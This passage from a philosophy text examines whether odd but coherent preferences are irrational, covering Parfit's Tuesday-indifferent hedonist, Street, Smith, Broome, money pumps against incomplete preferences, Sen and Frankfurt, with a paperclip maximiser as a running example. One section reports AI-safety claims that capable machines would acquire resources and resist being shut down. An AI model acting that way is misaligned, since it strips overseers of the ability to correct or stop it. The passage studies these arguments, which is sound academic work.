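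Parfit answers the complaint that the case is too bizarre to judge by comparing it with cruder versions of attitudes people really have. Many people care less about pain the further in the future it is. Parfit imagines a man who cares equally about everything in the next 12 months and half as much about everything later. This man would choose three weeks of pain 13 months from now over two weeks of pain 11 months from now, because he counts the three weeks as one and a half. Many people also care more about their own community. Parfit's "Within-a-Mile" altruist gives generously after a flood less than a mile from his home but won't help people a quarter of a mile further out. Each man cares less about some suffering because it falls beyond an arbitrary line in time or space.

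A Humean will ask why the line between Tuesdays and other days is arbitrary. If reasons depend on what a person cares about, the hedonist's indifference may itself make the day matter for him. Parfit's argument assumes that it can't. Most people would agree with Parfit, but this assumption is a judgement about reasons, and a Humean can accept the facts about calendars and pain without accepting it.

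### Paying on Monday and again on Tuesday

A Humean who accepts the coherence axioms could fault the hedonist without any such judgement if the man turned out to be incoherent. In the original case, he has the usual attitude to whatever is happening to him on a Tuesday, once Tuesday comes. Suppose he will pay up to a dollar to avoid each unit of pain he cares about. His clinic has booked him in for Wednesday with a good surgeon, which will mean 10 units of pain. A clumsy surgeon is free on Tuesday afternoon, which would mean 60. The pain counts for him as follows:

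| When he chooses | Tuesday operation | Wednesday operation |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 0 | 10 |
| Tuesday morning | 60 | 10 |

On Monday, he pays the clinic $8 to move the operation to Tuesday, which saves him 10 units of pain that he cares about. On Tuesday morning, he pays $40 to move it back, which saves him 50. He ends up with his original booking and $48 less. On both days, he would prefer to have that booking and the $48.

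His preferences are consistent on each day and never circular, although the case looks like the money pump. If coherence only requires consistency among the attitudes an agent has at one time, he is coherent. He can also protect himself if he foresees on Monday that he will change his mind, by paying an extra dollar for a booking that nobody can alter. He has then spent $9 to avoid 10 units of pain, which is a good bargain by Monday's standards. Nobody has exploited him, but on Tuesday he suffers 60 units instead of 10.

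The man knows exactly how much Tuesday will hurt, and on Monday he gives that pain no weight. In *John Danaher on the Superintelligent Will*, an online discussion, one commenter suggests that he gets the wrong answer because he forgets to add in the utility from future Tuesdays, but he hasn't forgotten it. The commenter is closer to right in adding that the man's utility isn't constant from one day to the next.

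The man who favours the next 12 months reverses himself in the same way. After two months, his possible ordeals are 11 and 9 months away, so he counts both in full and wants the shorter one. But the Within-a-Mile altruist never reverses himself while he stays in the same house. So an arbitrary line need not make a person's preferences unstable, and any fault that all three men share must be something other than instability.

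We can remove the instability from the hedonist too. Suppose he is always indifferent to Tuesday pain, even on Tuesdays. On Tuesday morning, he still gives no weight to the afternoon's 60 units of pain, so he won't pay to move the operation back. His utility function is the same every day. It adds up the pain he suffers on the other six days and ranks outcomes higher the less of it they contain.

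This version also avoids a possible criticism of the original case, that the hedonist has a reason on Monday to avoid the pain because he will want to avoid it on Tuesday. Subjectivists hold that reasons depend on an agent's desires, and if they mean his present desires, it is unclear whether they can say this. *Subjectivism about future reasons or the guise of caring* (Shemmer, 2020) takes up Parfit's charge that subjectivists cannot account for what we think about future reasons. When the indifference is constant, the man never wants to avoid the pain, so the critic cannot appeal to a later desire.

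### Street's defence of the hedonist

Sharon Street defends the constant version in *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009). She calls people like this ideally coherent eccentrics, meaning that they have very strange values but know all the relevant facts and make no mistake by their own standards. In her view, Humean constructivism, an agent's reasons depend on what follows from the agent's own values, given the facts. She accepts that an eccentric has reason to do eccentric things.

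She also thinks the hedonist looks less irrational when we imagine him in detail. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (Chappell 2009) describes her example, a man called Indy whose psychology changes in a weekly cycle. On Tuesdays he feels detached from pain, like a Buddhist monk walking calmly over hot coals, so he doesn't dread Tuesday's pain on Monday or regret it on Wednesday.

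Chappell objects that Indy may not be indifferent to Tuesdays. If someone locked him in a dungeon without a calendar, he could notice that pain had stopped bothering him and infer that it was Tuesday. His preferences may therefore reflect a difference in how pain feels, which even an ordinary hedonist would care about. A fair test has to keep the experiences the same and vary only the date. Chappell imagines a machine that produces the full experience of suffering. Indy can choose moderate suffering on Wednesday or intense suffering on Tuesday. If he chooses Tuesday, the machine makes him believe it is Wednesday, so his detachment doesn't help him.

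If Indy chooses Wednesday, he is sensible, but he does care about suffering on Tuesdays. If he chooses Tuesday, he is indifferent in the way Parfit meant, and Chappell still finds him just as irrational. So Street's sympathetic picture of Indy depends on his not really suffering. This doesn't refute her theory, because a Humean constructivist can insist that someone who truly doesn't care about the date's effect on him has no reason to choose Wednesday. But Street must then defend that claim without appealing to the monk.

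### An ideally coherent Caligula

Street takes her other well-known eccentric from *Morality as consistency in living* (1999), Allan Gibbard's discussion of Christine Korsgaard's Kantian ethics. Gibbard imagines an ideally coherent version of the Roman emperor Caligula, whose only aim is to make other people suffer as much as possible. This Caligula wants everyone to suffer every day of the week, so he draws no arbitrary line, and all his plans fit his aim.

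Korsgaard and Street disagree about how much follows from having values at all. As Walden explains it, Korsgaard thinks that using practical reason commits any agent to Kant's Categorical Imperative, from which particular duties follow. If she is right, Caligula contradicts something in his own position. Street denies that any "substantive moral conclusions" follow from valuing as such. She thinks the content of an agent's reasons depends on the particular values the agent happens to have, so her Caligula has good reason to torture people.

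Many readers find this harder to accept than the Tuesday case. Commenting on exapologist's *In Which My Metaethical Intuitions Have Finally Found a Home* (2013), a blog post about Street's work, a reader writing as Angra Mainyu reports part of her answer, which is to separate moral reasons from reasons overall. We may be reluctant to say that Caligula has reason to torture because it sounds as though we are calling torture morally permissible. Angra Mainyu thinks this has the surprising result that moral truths might be independent of everyone's attitudes even if truths about reasons are not, because Caligula, or aliens who hunt humans for sport, would plausibly not be morally good whatever anyone's attitudes were.

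That would make Caligula like Foot's man, whom we can call villainous but not inconsistent. It would also mean abandoning the idea that moral requirements give everyone reasons, which Korsgaard wanted to preserve.

exapologist prefers a middle view. Natural selection has given human beings a set of basic evaluative judgements, and reasons follow from these for members of our species. A human Caligula might then have reasons that his own aims don't reflect. But exapologist accepts that people vary somewhat in their basic judgements, and the view gives us no hold on the aliens, who would have their own.

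### Smith on unified desires

In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith offered a different way to criticise eccentric desires. Like Street, he starts from what agents already want. But he thinks rational deliberation includes looking for a more unified and systematically justified set of desires, much as people seeking reflective equilibrium look for principles that fit their judgements.

Suppose a woman wants to help her elderly neighbour, to give blood, and to stop for a driver whose car has broken down. She can make sense of all three desires by acquiring a more general one, that people in need get help. The general desire supports the particular ones, as a law of nature supports particular predictions. It also counts against any desire that doesn't fit, such as a wish not to stop for drivers with red hair. Smith thinks a more unified set of desires is rationally preferable, and that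 an agent can therefore gain or lose desires by reasoning well.

This gives a good explanation of what is wrong with the hedonist. He wants to avoid pain on every day of the week except Tuesday. A general desire to avoid pain would unify these desires, and only his indifference to pain on Tuesdays doesn't fit. This criticism appeals to his own desires, so it doesn't need Parfit's assumption that there are reasons independent of them.

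Smith's argument needs a rule about what counts as unified. The hedonist could reply that he already has a single general desire, to avoid non-Tuesday pain. Goodman raised a similar problem about prediction with an invented colour, "grue". A thing is grue if it is green and has been examined before some future date, or if it is blue and has not. All the emeralds examined so far are both green and grue, so we need some reason to predict that the next one will be green. Likewise, Smith needs some reason to treat pain as one kind of thing and non-Tuesday pain as an artificial one.

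Smith also makes a stronger claim, that when we say there is a reason to do something, we mean that all of us would want it done in those circumstances if we were fully rational. There are reasons in this sense only if the desires of fully rational agents would converge. His evidence is that people who argue about morality often come to agree, which suggests that further argument would produce more agreement. He discusses a successful criminal who thinks he has reason to get rich no matter how much it harms others, and who still thinks so although nearly everyone disagrees. Smith accuses him of intellectual arrogance for ignoring their arguments.

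### Objections to convergence

The criminal might be arrogant, but an ideally coherent Caligula doesn't have to be. He could listen to everybody, understand every argument, and find that none of them starts from anything he wants. His desires are also more unified than those of almost any real person. If unity were all that mattered, a woman who cares about her children, jazz and prison reform ought to stop caring about two of them to match him.

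Smith could answer that unity is valuable only when a general desire justifies several particular ones, and that single-mindedness is not unity of this kind. But then a person with only one desire has nothing to systematise, so the method would not change that desire. People who begin with different desires may also reach different but equally unified sets, much as Anna and Ben did with their rules about chance.

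The evidence from moral argument is weak for a related reason. People who come to agree about slavery share a human upbringing and a long evolutionary history, and most of them disliked suffering before the argument began. Their agreement is some evidence of how other humans would respond, but much weaker evidence of how every possible rational agent would.

In "Do the Desires of Rational Agents Converge?" (1999), David Sobel found Smith's case unconvincing, partly because of how it handles ordinary tastes. Someone who likes wine has a reason to go to the wine bar, while someone who likes beer has a reason to go to the pub. Smith counts these tastes as part of a person's circumstances, so all fully rational agents could agree that someone who likes wine should go to the wine bar. But then we need to explain why we can't treat Caligula's taste for torture the same way. If we can, fully rational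 agents could easily agree that someone who enjoys torture should torture, which is not the convergence Smith had in mind.

In a later paper, *A constitutivist theory of reasons*, Smith (2013) asks what an agent must be like to be good as an agent. One requirement is instrumental coherence. The strength of a desire for some means should be proportional to the strength of the final desire behind it and to the probability that the means will work. If the hedonist's desire to avoid Wednesday's pain has a strength of 10, and he thinks a payment has a 90 per cent chance of preventing it, his desire to pay should have a strength of 9. Both the hedonist and Caligula can easily meet this requirement.

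Smith goes on to argue that an ideal agent would also want to help other agents keep their capacities to think and act, and would want not to interfere when they use them. A planner has a fairly clear reason to want nobody to interfere with his own thinking, and Caligula certainly wants that for himself. But it is much harder to see why he would be inconsistent if he did not want it for his victims.

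### Broome and the moderate Humean

Many people who reject convergence still think that rationality requires coherence. On their view, an agent can rationally want anything, as long as its preferences satisfy transitivity and the other axioms. In *Can a Humean Be Moderate?* (1993), Broome calls this the moderate Humean view and argues that it is unstable. An extreme Humean doesn't think that rationality requires even coherence.

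Broome's example is Maurice, who faces three choices about how to spend a holiday:

| Options | Maurice chooses | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Rome or mountaineering | Rome | Mountaineering frightens him |
| Home or Rome | Home | Sightseeing bores him |
| Home or mountaineering | Mountaineering | Staying at home would be cowardly |

He seems to prefer home to Rome, Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to home, which violates transitivity. But Maurice can explain himself. Staying at home after turning down Rome is pleasant, while staying at home after turning down a mountain is shameful. If we count these as different outcomes, his ranking has no circle in it:

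1. home, having turned down Rome
2. Rome
3. mountaineering
4. home, having turned down mountaineering

Maurice's explanation is sensible, like Alf's about the apples, but anyone can give an explanation of the same form. With three options, there are three pairs to choose from. If we describe each outcome by what the chooser takes and what he turns down, we get six outcomes, and each appears in only one choice. No combination of these choices can then form a circle, so the moderate Humean's requirement of transitivity rules none out.

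Suppose Maurice has a brother who makes the same choices for a different reason. The brother says that home is delightful after he has turned down a place with a four-letter name, and dreadful otherwise. We would like to call his preferences circular, which requires treating home as the same option whichever holiday he turned down. That assumes a rational person would be indifferent between staying home after turning down Rome and staying home after turning down the mountains, unless the two differed in more than spelling. The moderate Humean can't assume this, because it is a claim about what it is rational to care about, and moderate Humeans are committed to making no such claims.

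Broome proposes that we count outcomes as different only when they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Cowardice counts as such a difference, but the number of letters in "Rome" does not. This restores transitivity as a real requirement by limiting which preferences are rational, the kind of limit Parfit defended when he said that the day of the week is no reason to prefer agony.

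The moderate Humean might try a weaker requirement, that Maurice prefer staying at home after turning down Rome to staying at home after turning down the mountains. His ranking is transitive only if he has this preference. But nobody can offer Maurice a choice between those two outcomes, since what he turns down depends on what else is on offer. Broome calls such preferences nonpractical. Maurice's brother can therefore claim whichever ones he needs, and a Humean who looks only at choices cannot contradict him.

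A better reply is that we should describe a person's options according to what he cares about. Maurice blushes when people call him a coward, and he would pay to keep his refusal secret. If his brother shows signs of caring about spelling only when someone points out the circle, we can reasonably conclude that he is making it up. This reply gives transitivity some content without saying what anyone should care about. But it also implies that the brother's choices are entirely coherent if he really does care about spelling. The reply is also hard to apply to simple systems. An engineer examining the trading program that swaps tickets in a circle might find nothing that settles whether the program treats Amsterdam as one destination or several.

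A Humean who isn't satisfied with that can take an extreme view, which Hume's remark about choosing the lesser good suggests he might have accepted. But the extreme view implies that there is nothing irrational about the trading program's losses, or about a person who trades in the same way and cannot explain why.

### One odd goal and no argument for it

A machine that wants only paperclips does better than the hedonist on several of these tests. Its preferences don't change between Monday and Tuesday, so nobody can exploit such a change to take its money. It values identical paperclips equally. Because it has only one desire, it should easily meet Smith's demand for unity. It also doesn't need Maurice's fine distinctions, because forty paperclips are worth the same to it whatever it turned down.

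Oddly, this makes it easier to show that an agent is irrational if it cares about pain on six days out of seven than if it never cares about pain. Parfit similarly says that a man who cares about nobody else is deplorable but may not be irrational, while the Within-a-Mile altruist is irrational. A critic can appeal to the altruist's existing concern for others and ask why an extra quarter of a mile should matter. The critic could argue the same way with a system that tried to protect everybody except the residents of one street. With the paperclip machine, the critic has no shared concern to start from.

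The machine's lack of an argument for its goal is no more decisive than Talia's was. But Parfit exempts a liking for cold showers because of how they feel to the person, and that exemption doesn't cover a machine that gets no enjoyment from paperclips. Its goal is more like what he calls a desire for achievement. He thinks some of these desires may be irrational, such as the desire to stay down a cave longer than anyone else.

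The remaining and simplest charge is that the machine wants something that is in no respect worth wanting. Hume and Street would reject it. Broome's argument makes it harder for a moderate Humean to dismiss the charge just because it is about what is worth caring about, since he needs some judgements of that kind himself to fault people for choosing in circles. But he could accept that a few things don't matter, such as spelling and the days of the week, without adding paperclips to the list. Calling the machine irrational on this ground requires the further judgement that a heap of paperclips nobody will ever use isn't worth having. That is easy to believe, but the machine's own preferences don't commit it to agreeing, and, as Bostrom said of the hedonist, it could plan just as well if the judgement were true.

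## Agents that cannot compare one value with another

A machine whose only goal is to make paperclips never has to weigh one good against another. Most people care about several things and sometimes can't say which matters more. Jean-Paul Sartre described a student who came to him for advice during the German occupation of France. The student wanted to avenge his brother, who had died in the fighting of 1940, by escaping to England and joining the Free French forces. But his mother lived alone with him, and he was her only consolation. If he stayed, he would certainly help one person, whereas if he left to serve a whole nation, he might get stuck in a camp in Spain or spend the war filling in forms.

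The student has two values and no ranking of the options in front of him. Another agent might rank every option it could face and still have no opinion about the ranking itself, such as whether a kinder ranking would be better. Decision theorists have mostly discussed agents like the student, while the economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Harry Frankfurt were more interested in agents that never evaluate their own preferences.

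### Gaps and small improvements

The completeness axiom requires that for any options A and B,

A ≽ B or B ≽ A.

If only one of these holds, the agent prefers one option to the other. If both hold, she is indifferent. If neither holds, she has a preferential gap and violates the axiom.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that completeness holds automatically for economists who define preferences as dispositions to choose. On that definition, the student can't have a gap in his preferences, because he has to do something and whatever he does will show what he preferred. Most philosophers instead take a preference to be a judgement that explains a choice. In that sense, the student could leave for England without ever judging that leaving was better, for instance by tossing a coin.

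He might also toss a coin if he were indifferent, so we need a way to tell indifference from a gap. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, uses small improvements to do this. Suppose a woman can have either of two pots, each containing ten dollar bills, and prefers neither. If someone adds an eleventh bill to one pot, she will prefer that pot. Now suppose she can have either a Fabergé egg or her long-lost wedding album, and again prefers neither. If someone adds a dollar to the egg, she might well still prefer neither.

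The same test works for the student. Let S be staying, F leaving, and S+ staying with an extra sack of coal. He prefers S+ to S. If he were indifferent between S and F, transitivity would require him to prefer S+ to F. But the extra coal doesn't make him prefer staying to leaving, so he isn't indifferent between S and F. Since he doesn't prefer either, he has a gap between them.

This doesn't show that the two options are incomparable in themselves, because a man who is sure that one is much better but doesn't know which would also be unmoved by the coal. An unanswered question isn't always a gap, either. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, treats a preference as a disposition to rank two things a certain way when comparing them. A person can therefore prefer one thing to another before she has thought about either, just as a calculator can add two numbers without having stored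 their sum. On this account, the student has a gap only if he would still lack a ranking after comparing the two options.

### Jeffrey's weaker demand

Many philosophers deny that rationality requires completeness, which means being able to compare any two options. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, completeness would require an agent to be able to compare making two more people literate with enabling two more to reach the age of sixty. One reason to doubt that an agent must be able to do this is that rationality may govern only the judgements a person actually makes.

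Richard Jeffrey proposed a compromise in 1983, which most decision theorists now accept. An agent's preferences may have gaps, but they must be coherently extendible, meaning that one could fill the gaps without breaking any of the other requirements, such as transitivity.

The student meets Jeffrey's demand. His only firm preference is for S+ over S, so he could complete his ranking transitively by putting F at the top, in the middle or at the bottom. He doesn't have to adopt any of these rankings to meet the demand.

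The demand still excludes some agents. Suppose a collector prefers a clock to a vase, the vase to a rug, the rug to a lamp, and the lamp to the clock. She has no preference about the clock and the rug, or about the vase and the lamp. Her preferences will still form a circle however she fills those gaps. So an agent can't excuse a conflict among the preferences she has by saying that she lacks others. The trading program that swapped tickets in a circle fails for the same reason.

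### The egg and the album

Defenders of completeness have tried to show that gaps can cost an agent money. In the simplest version of the argument, suggested by Ruth Chang, the woman owns the egg, and a dealer tells her in advance that he will offer two swaps. In the first, he gives her the album for her egg. In the second, he gives her the egg back in return for the album and a dollar. She has no preference between the egg and the album, so she might accept the first swap. She also has no preference between the album and the egg minus a dollar, so she might then accept the second and end up with her original egg and a dollar less.

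She could refuse either swap without acting against her preferences, whereas the traveller with circular preferences wanted every trade. Gustafsson calls this a non-forcing money pump and points out that it would be a poor scheme for a swindler. If the woman keeps the album, the dealer has only exchanged an album for an egg.

Thornley describes a policy that removes even the chance of loss. Under this policy, an agent never chooses anything she likes less than an option she has already turned down. If the woman swaps the egg for the album, she has turned down the egg, so she won't then accept the egg minus a dollar.

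Thornley shows that the policy will never make her act against her preferences, provided that her strict preferences are transitive, she knows which offers are coming, and she can predict her own later choices. Suppose she can take X now or wait and choose between Y and Z. She will wait only if there is at least one later option that she doesn't like less than X. If the policy rules out Y, she must like Y less than X. The policy would then conflict with her preferences only if she liked Z less than Y. But then, by transitivity, she would like Z less than X as well, so she would not have waited.

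### A pump that forces her to pay

Gustafsson has a more elaborate scheme, which he calls the Precaution Money Pump. In terms of the egg and the album, the woman starts with the egg and knows that the dealer will make up to four offers:

| Offer | If she accepts | If she refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | She keeps the egg and pays $1 | She gets offer 2 |
| 2 | She keeps the egg and pays $2 | She gets offer 3 |
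| 3 | She gets the album | She gets offer 4 |
| 4 | She gets the album and pays $1 | She keeps the egg and pays nothing |

None of these small payments makes her prefer the egg to the album or the album to the egg. Gustafsson assumes that she follows a rule of precaution, under which she should not pass up an option for a later choice that might leave her with something worse than that option and can't leave her with anything she prefers to it.

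She reasons backwards from the last offer. At offer 4 she has no preference, so she might accept or refuse. At offer 3 she would accept the album for nothing, because refusing might leave her with the album minus a dollar and can't lead to anything she prefers to the album. At offer 2 she is therefore choosing between the egg minus $2 and the album, and she might pick either. At offer 1 she pays $1 to keep the egg, because refusing might lead her to pay $2 for it and can't lead to anything she prefers. She could have kept the egg for nothing by refusing all four offers.

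Thornley's policy also blocks this scheme, because she won't pay $2 for the egg after refusing to pay $1 for it, or pay $1 for the album after refusing it for free. She therefore knows at the start that refusing will leave her with either the egg or the album, at no cost.

Gustafsson accepts that a policy of this kind would block his argument if rationality required people to follow it, but he denies that it does. Suppose the woman reaches offer 4 after planning to keep the egg. She had ruled out buying the album for a dollar because she could have had it free. That lost chance is now a sunk cost, and she has no preference between the two remaining options, so Gustafsson can't see what would be irrational about changing her mind and buying the album.

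This is a good argument that she may break the policy, but it doesn't show that she will. If she knows that she always sticks to it, she has no need to pay a dollar as a precaution against herself. Gustafsson answers that his case for precaution doesn't depend on what she expects to do. He relies on the principle that only the options still open can affect whether a choice is rational. Someone who rejects that principle can say that refusing the first offer was sensible, and that her mistake would be abandoning her policy at the last offer. So his argument succeeds only against people who already agree that past options should not matter. It is not obvious that the woman does anything wrong by letting past options matter when her preferences leave the choice open.

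### What the theorems assume

Thornley's interest in the policy comes from a debate about machine intelligence. Writers on AI safety have often claimed that "coherence theorems" show that unless an agent behaves as if it were maximising expected utility, it will sometimes choose a strategy that is worse by its own standards. They add that very capable machines will avoid such strategies and so will be expected-utility maximisers. Many also argue that such machines would tend to acquire resources and resist being shut down.

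According to Thornley, no such theorems exist. The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern and of Savage are about which preferences a utility function can represent, not about losing money. Dutch book arguments involve sure losses, but they constrain an agent's degrees of belief rather than its preferences. The complete class theorem shows that an agent avoids inferior policies only by maximising expected utility, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive. Gustafsson's money pumps for transitivity, independence and continuity also assume completeness. An agent with gaps in its preferences can't be an expected-utility maximiser, because a utility function gives every option a number and any two numbers can be compared.

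A commenter on Thornley's post objected that a theorem of this kind is easy to prove. If an agent has a price for swapping any possible world for any other, and no series of swaps can return it to the same world with less money, then its preferences can't be circular. Thornley agreed that this is a theorem but replied that ruling out circular preferences is much less than showing that the agent maximises expected utility. The commenter had already conceded that the example assumes completeness, since the agent has a price for every swap. Thornley and the commenter also disagreed about how serious the original error was, with the commenter thinking that people who describe a theorem in ordinary English can't be expected to list every assumption.

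Such a description should include completeness, though, because that is the assumption the student's preferences don't meet. An agent that cared about several things might have gaps in its preferences like his, yet plan very capably and never lose money because of them. The gaps wouldn't be evidence that it reasons badly. That doesn't make such a machine safe, since it could have firm and terrible preferences about everything else.

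### Sen's rational fool

Most agents in economic models can rank any two options. In *Rational Fools* (1977), Sen complained that economists use this single complete ranking to represent too many things: a person's interests, his welfare, his idea of what he should do, and what he actually chooses. Such a person may be consistent, Sen writes, but he "must be a bit of a fool" if he has no use for the differences between these things (quoted in *Sen on Economic Rationality*, 2006).

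Sen imagines a stranger who asks a local man the way to the railway station. The man points to the post office and asks the stranger to post a letter for him on the way. The stranger agrees, intending to open it and see if it contains anything valuable. Neither man is inconsistent, and each is trying to get as much as he can from the other. Sen argues that ordinary life would be impossible if everybody answered questions like this.

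Amartya Sen distinguishes between sympathy and commitment as motives. A person acts from sympathy when other people's welfare affects her own, as when she helps a friend because his distress upsets her. She acts from commitment when she does something although she expects another option to be better for her. Sympathy fits into a single ranking of what is good for her, but commitment separates what she chooses from what benefits her, so one ranking can't accurately represent both her choices and her welfare.

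### Ranking the rankings

Sen wanted a richer structure. Suppose Marta has a free Saturday and a neighbour in hospital. She can go to the cinema, telephone the neighbour, or spend the day at the hospital. Three rankings describe different things about her:

| What the ranking describes | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her interests, leaving out sympathy | Cinema | Telephone | Hospital |
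| Her interests, including sympathy | Telephone | Cinema | Hospital |
| Her actual choices | Telephone | Hospital | Cinema |

If she had to choose between the cinema and the hospital, she would go to the hospital out of what Sen calls commitment, even though the cinema would be better for her with her sympathy counted.

Suppose Marta also thinks that the most moral ranking puts the hospital first, the telephone second and the cinema last. She can now ask how moral each of her three rankings is. One simple way is to count the pairs of options on which each agrees with the moral ranking. Her actual choices agree on two pairs out of three, her interests with sympathy on one, and her interests without sympathy on none. From best to worst, the result is:

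1. the most moral ranking
2. her actual choices
3. her interests, including sympathy
4. her interests, leaving out sympathy

Sen calls a ranking of rankings a meta-ranking, and his own abstract example comes out in this order. He doesn't require anyone to count pairs or a meta-ranking to be complete. A complete one would be hard to produce for more than a few options, because three options can be ranked in six ways even without ties, and ten in 3,628,800.

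The meta-ranking contains more information than the moral ranking alone. Even if Marta won't do the best thing, it matters whether she acts on her present compromise or stops considering her neighbour altogether. Sen adds that people can rank their preferences by standards other than morality, such as a political programme or the tastes they wish they had. Someone might wish she enjoyed vegetarian food more or smoking less.

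Gustafsson objects to a related use of second-order preferences, in which agents resist money pumps because they have a higher-order preference for sticking to their plans. He argues that an agent's overall preferences should already include anything she cares about, which makes a separate level unnecessary. The same could be said of Marta, because her choices already reflect whatever weight she gives to morality. This is a fair point if we only want to predict what she will do on Saturday. But someone who knew only that she would telephone couldn't tell whether she thought it was the right thing to do or a compromise she was slightly ashamed of, and her response to an argument that she ought to visit would depend on which it was.

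### Frankfurt's wanton and Jeffrey's smoker

Frankfurt drew a similar distinction in 1971 to explain what makes someone a person. A first-order desire is a desire to do or have something, and a second-order desire is a desire about one's desires. *Frankfurt's Theory*, an online summary, gives his example of a psychologist who treats drug addicts. She may want to crave the drug so that she knows what the craving is like, without wanting the craving to make her take it. If she did want the craving to make her take the drug, she would have what Frankfurt calls a second-order volition.

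A wanton is a creature with no second-order volitions. Frankfurt counts all non-human animals, small children and possibly some adults as wantons. He illustrates the idea with two addicts. The unwilling addict craves the drug but also wants to refrain, and he wants to act on the second desire. When he takes the drug, he feels defeated by his craving. The wanton addict may have the same conflicting desires, but he doesn't care which one he acts on.

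The wanton can be intelligent. He may find a dealer in a strange town, compare prices, and hide his habit from his employer for years. Frankfurt says that a wanton can reason and deliberate about how to do what he wants. But the wanton never considers whether his desires are desirable.

Jeffrey showed in "Preference among Preferences" (1974) how decision theory can describe the unwilling addict. In his version of the theory, people rank propositions by how good it would be for each to be true. "I smoke" is a proposition, and so is "I prefer smoking to not smoking". A smoker can therefore prefer smoking to not smoking and also prefer that he preferred not smoking. These preferences don't contradict each other, because the first is about smoking and the second is about what he prefers.

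Jeffrey's account needs no attitude beyond ordinary preference. That is an advantage, but it also means a higher-order preference has no automatic authority over the others. Gary Watson made a related criticism of Frankfurt in 1975. If the addict has never considered whether his second-order volitions are any good, he seems to be a wanton about those. Adding a third level would only raise the same problem there. A person may wish she cared less about strangers because her friends laugh at her for caring, and there is no reason to think this wish represents her better than her kindness does.

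### Comparing moral theories

Meta-rankings put rankings in order but don't show how to choose when a person is unsure which ranking is right. William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord discuss one method in *Moral Uncertainty* (2020). It treats uncertainty about morality much as decision theory treats uncertainty about facts. Let p₁ be a person's confidence in theory 1, and let C₁(a) be how choiceworthy option a is if that theory is true. The expected choiceworthiness of a is

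EC(a) = p₁ × C₁(a) + p₂ × C₂(a) + … + pₙ × Cₙ(a),

and the person should choose an option for which this sum is greatest.

Suppose Sartre's student is torn because he is unsure about two principles. According to the family principle, people owe most to those who depend on them. According to the civic principle, they owe most to their country when it is under attack. He is 70 per cent confident in the family principle and 30 per cent confident in the civic one:

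| | Family principle (0.7) | Civic principle (0.3) | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 10 | 0 | 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7 |
| Leave | 4 | 10 | 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 10 = 5.8 |

So he should stay. But the numbers in the two columns may not be on the same scale. If the civic principle only determines how the options compare by its own standard, we could double its numbers without changing the principle, just as we could measure a room in half-metres. Leaving would then score 2.8 + 6 = 8.8, staying would still score 7, and he should go to England. Leaving scores higher whenever we multiply the civic numbers by more than 1.4.

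Utility functions have the same limitation when we compare people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that even if two travellers assign the same utilities to their holidays, we can't say that sending one to Cardiff and the other to Bangkok would produce the same total utility as swapping their destinations. The student likewise needs to know whether deserting his mother under the family principle is as bad as deserting his country under the civic one.

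He could give every theory the same range, with 0 for its worst option and 1 for its best. Each theory would then have a difference of 1 between staying and leaving, and he would follow the one he found more probable. This is a strange result if one theory treats the choice as trivial and the other treats it as a matter of life and death. When no better comparison is available, MacAskill and his colleagues prefer to scale the theories so that the values they assign vary equally over a large set of options. A theory that treats most choices as trivial can then count for a lot in the few it treats as serious. But the result depends on which options go into the set, and some theories only rank options, without assigning them numbers.

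The student's original difficulty may therefore come back. If he thinks any multiplier between 1 and 2 would be reasonable, some reasonable scales favour staying and others favour leaving. Each completes his ranking coherently, and he has no grounds for choosing one. The formula still helps him a little by showing that his decision depends on whether the multiplier is above 1.4. For someone 95 per cent confident in the family principle, the multiplier would have to exceed 11.4 to favour leaving, so that person could stay without settling the exact scale.

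### An agent with one value

A paperclip maximiser doesn't have the student's trouble, because it can rank any two outcomes by counting the paperclips. It also passes the small-improvement test. It is indifferent between two heaps of forty paperclips, but adding one to either heap makes it prefer that heap. Its preferences are complete, so neither the egg scheme nor the album scheme could get anything from it.

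The machine has so little trouble because it has nothing to compare. One ranking describes what it cares about, what it thinks it should do, and what it chooses, so Sen's distinctions make no difference to it. If it pursues paperclips without considering its own desires, it is also a wanton. If we apply the formula for moral uncertainty to it, all its confidence goes to a single theory. Then p₁ is 1 and every other term is 0, so EC(a) = C₁(a), and the formula returns the machine's original ranking.

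A cleverer machine of this kind could have second-order preferences in Jeffrey's sense. It could see that it will make more paperclips if it keeps wanting them than if it starts wanting staples, and so prefer to keep wanting them. It might even have a second-order volition by Frankfurt's definition. But it would have reached this preference by counting paperclips again, so it would still have only one value. Marta, by contrast, can find fault with her own choices because she also cares about something they don't fully reflect.

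### Whether the fool and the wanton are irrational

Sen's fool isn't incoherent, and Sen acknowledges that the man may be rational in a limited sense. But Sen doesn't seem to accept the economists' definition of rationality. According to the abstract of an authorised translation, *Rational fools* (2015), the economists' picture of man implies an "arbitrarily narrow definition of rationality". On that reading, Sen is criticising the definition at least as much as the person, and a better definition would allow for reasoning about one's commitments.

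In Fogal and Worsnip's terms, the fool has no structural fault. Whether he has a substantive one depends on what he misses. The stranger who plans to open the letter takes no account of a strong reason not to, and Parfit could call that failure to respond to reasons irrational. But a saint might have only one ranking, which happens to be the right one. She does what is best for everybody, never notices any difference between that and what she wants, and wouldn't see the use of a meta-ranking. By Sen's description she is also a bit of a fool, yet she responds to the reasons she has better than almost anyone. So having no meta-ranking can't itself be a failure of substantive rationality. However, if her ranking ever turned out to be wrong, she would have no other standard that might reveal the error.

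Frankfurt's criticism is even further from a charge of irrationality, since he allows that the wanton may reason as well as anybody. He holds that the wanton lacks something essential to being a person. The wanton still has beliefs and plans that we can criticise, so he isn't arational like a thermostat. If he wants the drug, believes he needs his keys to get it, and can't be bothered to look for them, he is irrational in the ordinary structural way.

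The unwilling addict is more open to the charge of irrationality than the wanton. If he judges that he should stop and takes the drug anyway, he is irrational by Scanlon's test, while the wanton, who has made no such judgement, is not. This may seem unfair, since the unwilling addict cares about his desires and the wanton doesn't. The trading program similarly fared worse under Gilboa's definition once it could review its trades, but its circular preferences had broken an axiom all along. The wanton's preferences need not break any. If he has a fault before he forms an opinion about his craving, it is that he gives no weight to his good reasons to stop.

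## An agent that judges its goals by those same goals

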